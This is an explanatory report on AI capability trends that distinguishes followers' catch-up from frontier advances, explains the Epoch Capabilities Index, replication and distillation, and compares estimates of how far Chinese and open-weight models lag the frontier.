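# Catching up and advancing the frontier in AI capability trends

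## What separates catching up from advancing the frontier?

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. Progress beyond it is a frontier advance, and progress toward a level that some model has already reached is catch-up. Developers whose models set the frontier are leaders, and developers whose models reach levels already set by others are followers. A developer's role can change from one month to the next.

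Charts of AI capability rarely distinguish catching up from advancing the frontier. A typical chart plots test scores against release dates. A developer's line may climb steeply because its researchers keep discovering how to do new things, or because they started far behind and others had already shown what works. Nobody can tell which from the slope alone. The difference matters when extrapolating the line, because catch-up ends once the developer reaches the frontier, while discovery has no fixed end point.

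### What the charts measure

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Researchers test what a model can do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles with a marking scheme. A benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models all score near zero and later models all score near full marks, and researchers can't tell which model is better when the scores are so close.

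A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field). The method behind it, Item Response Theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Epoch AI also draws an analogy with chess, where players have Elo ratings and puzzles can have them too: models are like the players and benchmarks like the puzzles. Each model has one underlying capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a logistic curve connects them:

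expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

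Epoch estimates the difficulties and all the other numbers together from the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make those benchmarks comparable, much as students who sat two exams allow a school to compare the exams. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts.

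The estimate uses only benchmark scores. It ignores release dates, training compute, and who learned what from whom, so it can't distinguish a laboratory's gains by discovery from its gains by imitation. The single number is also a simplification, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges. The paper found that Claude models did better than the method predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A high index also doesn't guarantee usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

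### The parallel in growth economics

Economists know this pattern from the growth of countries. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained it with machinery. When the leading country replaces an old machine, it gains only what engineers have learned since it bought that machine. A country whose machines were out of date even when new can jump straight to best practice, so it gains more from the same purchase. But each jump leaves a smaller one to make next time, so Abramovitz called the process "self-limiting". Among 16 industrial countries between 1870 and 1979, those that began further behind grew faster, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between initial productivity and later growth. The sign flipped between 1938 and 1950, and Abramovitz added that backwardness helps only countries with the skills and institutions to use what they borrow. Barro and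 Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, derive the same slowdown from costs. Followers converge because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, and their growth slows as copying gets more expensive.

### Three tests, and where they disagree

Suppose a laboratory releases a model that scores ten index points higher than its last one. There are at least three ways to decide whether that progress was catching up or advancing the frontier, and they give different answers often enough that the choice of method matters.

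Under the position test, all that matters is a model's level relative to the existing record. If a developer moves from A to B while the record stands at F, the part of the gain up to F is catch-up and anything above F is frontier advance. According to figures that Epoch AI drew from the index in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 stood at 157.7 in May 2026, and its Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 twelve days later. OpenAI already held the record at 161.7, so about 4.0 of Anthropic's 4.8 points were catch-up and 0.8 were frontier advance. The 0.8 is uncertain because the 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

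Whether a release advances the frontier also depends on which index is used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. On the software engineering version it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The same release therefore advanced the frontier in mathematics while catching up in software engineering. People outside the laboratories can judge a release only against the public frontier, which counts released models, so a public record may only match a model that a rival has kept in-house.

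A model passes the efficiency test if it reaches a level that earlier models have reached, but with less training compute than any of them used. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, probably passes. It scores 139.7 on the index, and the only earlier model at or above that level was OpenAI's o1, at 142.7. Epoch estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's at ten times that, though it calls the o1 figure a guess. R1 was three points short of the record, so it counts as catch-up by position, even though it probably set a record for efficiency. One weakness of this test is that an ordinary model will look like a breakthrough if the first developer to reach its level used far more compute than necessary.

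The provenance test classifies a gain by whether it depended on other developers' outputs or methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sorts the options for a laboratory with little compute in this way. Such a laboratory can find better algorithms and data on its own, rebuild techniques that others have shown to work (replication), or train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). Only its own discoveries give it a chance of overtaking the leaders, although Epoch adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake them later. R1 is a mixed case under this test. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that a model could be trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek followed within weeks of o1's full release, but with its own training algorithm.

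A follower that invents a more efficient attention method is hard to classify. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, and it needs a lot of memory on long texts because the computer has to store data about every earlier word. DeepSeek invented a way to compress that data, called multi-head latent attention, and used it in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The model scored 124.6 when the record was 127.6, so DeepSeek was still catching up, but with a method of its own. Epoch lists the method among the inventions that show real research talent at laboratories short of compute. The efficiency test may miss it entirely, because the method mainly saves memory when the model runs, and training compute does not include that. Leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers, and if one of them adopts the method in a record-setting model, that frontier advance will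 include an idea borrowed from a follower.

No single test is the correct one, since they serve different purposes, but defining "catch-up" and "frontier advance" by position alone avoids much of the confusion. Efficiency then measures how few resources catch-up now takes, and provenance identifies borrowed progress, the part of a follower's gains that depended on leaders' outputs, methods or hardware. Under these definitions, DeepSeek's gain from its attention method was catch-up but was not borrowed, a combination that would be impossible if all catch-up were copying.

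### What a closing gap does to a trend line

A hypothetical example shows how misleading one number can be when it covers both kinds of progress. The leader gains 14 points in a year, which is the actual pace of the ECI frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 (Epoch found 6 points a year for earlier and non-reasoning models). A follower starts the year 14 points behind the leader and ends it 5 points behind.

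| | Start of year | End of year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 150 | 164 | 14 |
| Follower | 136 | 159 | 23 |
| Gap | 14 | 5 | −9 |

All 23 points the follower gained are catch-up when judged by position, because the leader had already passed those levels. The leader gained 14 points over the same year, so the gap narrowed by 9 points.

The two developers improved by an average of 18.5 points a year, about a third faster than the frontier moved. Adding two more developers like the follower to the sample would raise the average to 20.75 without any change at the frontier.

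Extending the lines is worse. The follower closes 9 points a year and has 5 to go, so straight lines would cross in a little under seven months, after which the follower would pull away. But those 9 extra points a year came from catching up to results others had already reached, and only 5 such points remain. After that, the follower can keep gaining 23 points a year only by making discoveries much faster than the leader does. It might manage this, since Abramovitz's countries did sometimes change places and a laboratory may learn a great deal about research while catching up, but nothing in its record, including the slope, shows that it can.

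Meta narrowed its gap to the record for a year, and then the gap grew slightly. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, 11.6 points behind the record. A year later its Muse Spark scored 152.6, 6.0 points behind. Meta had gained 19.5 points while the record rose by 13.9, and if both had kept rising at those rates, Meta would have taken the lead by about May 2027. But by August 2026 its best model was at 155.2 and the record was at 162.5, a gap of 7.3. Some of this is due to timing, since OpenAI raised the record by three points two weeks after Muse Spark came out, and each score is uncertain by a few points either way. Still, Meta had added under three points in four months, well short of its earlier pace.

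Elon Musk's company xAI nearly caught up with the frontier, then fell behind again. It gained 16 points in the seven months to July 2025, when Grok 4 came within a point of the record. Over the next 13 months it gained 9 points while the record rose by 15. Closing the gap can explain why a follower slows to the frontier's pace, but not why it drops below that pace, so xAI must have had some further handicap, or the leaders some further advantage.

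The 9 extra points in the invented example measure how far the gap closed, not how much the follower borrowed. Suppose the follower had gained exactly 14 points and stayed 14 behind. Subtracting the leader's gain would leave zero, yet the follower could still be copying every step the leader takes, one year late. In growth theory, this is the normal case. In the model in *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), countries behind the frontier all end up growing at the frontier's rate because they keep adopting its technology, while their institutions and skills determine how far behind they settle. On a capability chart, this would produce two parallel lines. A follower that made every discovery for itself, a year after the leader, would produce the same lines, so only evidence of where its advances came from can distinguish the two cases.

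## How does a follower catch up, and why does it cost less?

A leader pays for many ideas that fail before it finds one that works. A follower can skip most of those failures by replicating the leader's methods or distilling the leader's model. Distillation also saves some of the computing that went into the leader's training. The savings can be very large for a single skill but shrink when the follower wants a model that is good at everything.

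### Replication

Followers learn methods from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, the others know that their own efforts are likely to succeed.

The clearest case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team approximately reproduced within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the detailed architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper. On targets from CASP14, a protein-prediction contest, the academic program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90% on a measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP and AlphaFold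 2 about 3 × 10^21. Because RoseTTAFold's results were worse, its lower compute use doesn't show that it was more efficient, and Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient program.

Reasoning models spread even faster. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch has heard informally that Anthropic rebuilt the technique about two weeks after the announcement. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which took about a tenth of o1's training compute if, as Epoch assumes, OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute afterwards. Any saving presumably came partly from DeepSeek's efficient base model, which did not build on o1.

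The basic method turned out to be simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers in a set format, with no examples of reasoning to copy. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same method took the small model Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 came out, so its training data can't have included o1's reasoning, which makes the gain a case of replication without distillation.

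Replication makes catching up cheaper, but it gives followers less of a relative advantage than one might expect. Even a follower that understands a new method immediately needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime. Followers also still have to experiment. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Leaders, in turn, learn from followers' papers and can outbid them for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

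### Three ways to distil

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the original sense of distillation, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. (Interconnects is a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.) A common way to do this is to minimise, at each position in a text,

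KL(T‖S) = Σ p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher gives "so" 60% and "therefore" 35%, the student learns from a single position that both are good continuations. But it needs the teacher's probabilities, and commercial interfaces don't expose enough of them. A follower can use this method with an open-weight teacher or one of its own, but not with a rival's closed model.

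Fine-tuning on written answers needs only the teacher's text. The student treats each token the teacher wrote as the correct one and learns to make it more probable. With enough samples, this moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, but the student needs more text because each position provides one token instead of a whole distribution. But the developer can discard bad samples. To build their training set, Guo and colleagues had a version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only correct answers with readable working. The final set had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation, with an average length of 5,355 tokens.

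In both methods, a student that learns from the teacher's texts never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student write its own attempt and using the teacher's probabilities to score every token in it. Training then minimises the same quantity with the roles reversed, KL(S‖T), which is large when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. If the student drops a minus sign in the third line of a solution, the penalty applies to that line. This method also needs the teacher's probabilities, so a follower that can only reach a rival's model through its public interface must use a cruder method, such as asking the model to grade whole answers.

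### Where distillation fits in training

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, people wrote the examples for fine-tuning. Today other models write many of them, and developers use a teacher model's written answers mostly at this stage.

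Reinforcement learning adds something that imitation can't, because the model can find solutions that no teacher showed it. In DeepSeek's algorithm, the model answers each question 16 times, and each answer's training signal depends on how its reward compares with the group's:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A weak model can therefore get stuck on hard problems, and distillation helps by making it good enough that some of its attempts succeed. From there it has to generate its own attempts and can't use a rival's outputs instead. Interconnects says generating these attempts takes most of the compute used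 in reinforcement learning.

Several of the newest post-training recipes end with on-policy distillation. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces the pattern to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, from January 2026. Xiaomi trained about six specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then used them all as teachers for one general student. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use ten or more teachers. Developers train the specialists separately because reinforcement learning on many subjects at once eventually improves some at the expense of others. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead combines its specialists by fine-tuning on their written reasoning. In all these cases the teachers are the developer's own models, so the word "distillation" in a technical report isn't evidence that anyone copied a rival.

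### What the experiments found

In 2023, training on a stronger model's outputs seemed unlikely to help a follower catch up. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style and became better at following instructions, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The paper concluded that open developers needed better base models.

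Two years later, the R1 experiments gave a very different result. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. (Epoch AI describes this as training on the teacher's probabilities, but the R1 paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples.) Guo and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. MATH is a set of competition problems easier than those in AIME, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

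| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. The students differ in more than size, since the two smallest started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is cleaner because the distilled model and the one trained by reinforcement learning started from the same base. The distilled model scored 25.6 points higher on AIME. Distillation also took much less work. The reinforcement learning run used more than five million attempts generated by the model itself (over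 10,000 steps of 512 attempts), while the distilled model was trained on 800,000 samples, each used two or three times.

A better reinforcement learning recipe can reverse that result. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base. One trained with a state-of-the-art recipe narrowly beats the R1-distilled model, while another, trained on questions that may have been too easy, does clearly worse. So distillation is a cheap way to get abilities that good reinforcement learning can also produce, at least at this size.

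How much a follower saves depends on which training steps are counted. Training R1 from its base model took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, and creating the fine-tuning data took only 5,000 of those hours. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter student on three passes over the data takes about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of R1's estimated total. But that leaves out the student's base model, which Alibaba had already trained and published. A laboratory that has to pre-train its own base model saves a far smaller share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, says that DeepSeek-V3 was a smaller student of R1, fine-tuned for about $10,000. This appears to be mistaken, because V3 and R1 are the same size and the R1 paper gives $10,000 as the cost of creating the fine-tuning data.

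Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the working, as opposed to the answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on solutions by three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the untrained student scored 0.8%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised this to 3.4%. With the commercial models' working included, it reached 52% to 55%:

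| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Working by Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Working by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Working by GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The gains on the harder test were small, and with Gemini as the teacher, almost all of the improvement came from the questions and answers alone. A strong teacher also mattered less than one might expect. In the paper's main experiments, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter open-weight teacher that was itself distilled from R1. The commercial models may have been at a disadvantage because their providers tend to show summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. Still, a follower doesn't always need access to a frontier model to teach a small model basic mathematics.

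The main change after 2023 was probably that students trained on the teacher's full working instead of just its answers. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, isolated the effect by having one teacher answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. Students with 14 billion parameters scored 74.7% on open-ended mathematics after training on the reasoning, and 53.6% after training on the plain answers. Base models had also improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student must already have had most of the knowledge and learned mainly how to use it. To that extent, the 2023 paper was right that the base model matters most.

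The reasoning samples, however, were 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so each took more compute to train on. Boizard and colleagues found that for the same training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning.

### Narrow tests and broad ones

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI infers from the models distilled from R1 that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Both estimates come from the same models and training data, so a claim that distillation saves some fixed factor means little without the name of the test.

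Specialising in one area can also make a model worse at others. Boizard and colleagues trained students on mathematics questions only. At 3 billion parameters, a student that learned from reasoning scored 12.0 points higher on open-ended mathematics than one that learned from plain answers, but 11.2 points lower on general open-ended tasks. Testing on mathematics alone would have missed that loss. At 14 billion parameters, the loss on general tasks was only 1.6 points.

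There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used several techniques besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters, and in head-to-head votes people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall, and token and parameter counts are imperfect measures of training compute. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

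R1 shows the same unevenness, although it is mainly a case of replication. It matched o1 on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) but scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where o1 scored 47.0%. One plausible reason is that a model can learn a way of working from a modest number of examples, but must learn facts one by one and use some of its capacity to store them. If so, a follower will look closest to the frontier on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and further behind on tests of factual knowledge.

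### Can a student pass its teacher?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that distillation "cannot be directly used to advance state-of-the-art model capabilities" because it needs an existing teacher model. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) goes further and calls distilled models "invariably bounded" by their teachers, even though its subtitle reports that simple distillation surpassed o1-preview, the early version of o1.

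What a student model learns depends partly on which of the teacher's answers the developer selects for training. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but given 64 attempts it solves 90.0% of them at least once. A student that trains only on the successful attempts learns from better work than the teacher usually produces.

DeepSeek's own pipeline is a test of this. An intermediate version of R1 generated the reasoning samples. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the original base model on the 800,000 samples and applied more reinforcement learning to get the final R1. So the final R1 came from a student the same size as its teacher, the intermediate version.

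| | Teacher | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

After fine-tuning alone, the student roughly equalled its teacher and was slightly ahead on AIME. After reinforcement learning, it was well ahead on Codeforces, a programming contest. The training data also included material from other sources, so the student's performance wasn't due entirely to the teacher, but the student clearly could surpass it.

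R1 didn't set an overall record, so this was still catch-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better candidate for a frontier advance. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that it overtook Anthropic's larger Opus model, and he credits much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Sonnet scored 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2024, against a record of 127.6 a month earlier. If Lambert is right, a partly distilled model probably set a new record. But he was writing as an outsider, and the teacher may have been a version of Opus that Anthropic never released.

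That possibility matters because leaders routinely distil their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, mentions that developers make smaller, more efficient versions of their flagship models. If the developer keeps the larger model in-house, its student can advance the public frontier while remaining below the true one. Distilling several specialist models into one student can advance even the true frontier. A student that only matches a mathematics specialist at mathematics and a coding specialist at coding may still score higher on a broad index than any earlier model.

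The safety report's claim therefore holds for the simplest case, in which a follower copies one rival's typical outputs and does nothing else. Selecting the best outputs, combining several teachers or adding reinforcement learning can each take a student further. A follower that trains on the outputs of a rival's public model has a harder time than DeepSeek had with its own model, because it usually can't see the full reasoning. Interconnects also reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Lambert thinks it possible but unlikely that a laboratory could overtake the leaders this way. Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond the frontier will require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, and a follower has to pay for both itself.

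## How far behind are the followers, and how is the lag measured?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best follower models from six weeks to ten months behind the frontier. Some of that spread is real, because followers are closer to the leaders in some subjects than in others. Much of the rest comes from differences in method. One analyst made two estimates for the same model on the same index, and they differed by a factor of two.

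### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released 4.3 months later on 20 January 2025, reached several of the same benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, uses this pair to illustrate two different questions about lag, which here have the same answer of 4.3 months. R1's backward-looking lag is how long it had been, in January 2025, since the frontier was at R1's level. The forward-looking lag starts from September 2024 and is the time followers would need to reach the level o1-preview had just set.

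In hindsight, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are the same interval. For current models, though, only the backward-looking lag can be measured, because nobody knows yet when a follower will match today's frontier. Averaging past lags doesn't solve this, because the average leaves out levels that no follower has reached yet, and some of those may turn out to have the longest lags. The WeirdML team therefore dates every lag by the follower's release, which at least makes this year's figure comparable with last year's.

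The two lags would be equal if leaders and followers improved steadily at the same pace, but they differ when the frontier has just jumped. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages their results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 was released, however, Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure that nine-point gap or how long Z.ai would need to close it.

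### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented the model as the end of the 6-to-12-month lead that American policymakers had been counting on. But Moonshot's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, acknowledged that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

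The most careful attempt to measure the lag is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, in which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's backward-looking lag in several ways on two indices. All figures are in months.

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from the record model just above K3 | 1.22 | 4.37 |
| Counting from the record model just below K3 | 1.61 | 5.29 |
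| Interpolating between the two | 1.48 | 5.27 |
| Comparing fitted curves | 2.89 | 6.08 |

The frontier moves only when a developer releases a model, so there is usually no earlier model with exactly the follower's score. Counting from the first model that scored above the follower understates the lag, and counting from the last one that scored below overstates it. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex.

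These brackets are narrow because American developers were setting records every few weeks, but brackets can be far wider. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored between o1-mini and o1 on Epoch AI's ECI. OpenAI had released o1-mini 130 days before R1 and the full o1 34 days before, so R1 was about four months or one month behind, depending on which of the two models it is compared with.

The alternative is to draw a smooth curve through each group's record models and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats leaders and followers alike and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But a curve fitted to years of data responds slowly when something changes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was well above the Chinese trend, so the curves gave nearly twice the lag that the neighbouring models did. thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that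 the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. On that index, the two methods roughly agree. Whether K3 was a breakthrough for Chinese AI or a continuation of its trend therefore depends more on the index than on the method.

The measured lag can depend on which benchmarks an index includes and how it weights them. Artificial Analysis chose the weights in its index by hand. By scaling01's count, 58% of the weight at the time was on agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 was strong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the scores to estimate how informative each benchmark is, and it includes hard mathematics, where K3 was weak. Before Epoch had tested the model, scaling01 used the correlation between the two indices to predict an ECI score of 158.3. The score calculated from actual results was 155.5.

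Even that number is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a width of 4.3 points, or almost four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The range of 4.37 to 5.29 months looks precise only because it leaves out this error.

scaling01 measured the forward-looking lag against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 through its Glasswing project. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, so scaling01 converted it to an ECI of about 161. K3 was 5.5 points short of that. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need a little under five months from July to close the gap. Adding the more than three months between April and July gives a lag of about eight months. Moonshot's fitted trend line, which needn't pass exactly through K3, gave 8.6 months, and Z.ai's gave 8.8. The trend line for the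 leading Chinese models as a group reached 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

The forward-looking lag is about twice the backward-looking one because the American record had risen by those same 5.5 points in roughly two months, between February and April.

A Chinese model then reached Mythos Preview's level sooner than scaling01 had forecast, at least on another index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level no closed model (one available only through its developer's own service) had reached before Fable 5.1. It had therefore passed the original Fable 5, which scaling01 had put at 160 on the ECI, about level with Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights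 on 4 November 2026, just under seven months after Mythos Preview and slightly earlier than scaling01's 90% interval for Moonshot, which began at 7.05 months.

This does not refute the forecast, which was about the ECI. K3 had looked almost four months closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI, so K3.1 Pro could be ahead of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and still score below 161 on the ECI.

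### Lags that grow between releases

On the day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, Fable 5.1 had been at that level for 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the intervening 29 days.

A backward-looking lag rises by a day each day until a follower releases something better. Raschka puts Kimi K3's lag at 95 days when its weights came out, a release Moonshot had planned for 27 July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, its lag would have reached about 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it, and averaged about 145 over that period. Any of these three numbers would be a fair description of how far behind K3 was.

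The lag also depends on which K3 release date is used. Moonshot made K3 available through its own service on 16 July, eleven days before the planned release of the weights. Using the earlier date gives a lag of about 84 days instead of 95. The 84-day figure is better for judging how good Moonshot's researchers are, while the 95-day figure is more relevant to concerns about what anyone can download.

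### The main estimates

Most estimates compare either Chinese models with American ones or open-weight models with closed ones. The two groups of followers overlap, since most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. They aren't identical, because Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed and Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one from a cyber version of the ECI and one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

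Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines tests from several fields. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that model comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier result.

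| Source | Date | Followers | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese models | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI | 4 on average |
| Digital Watch | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
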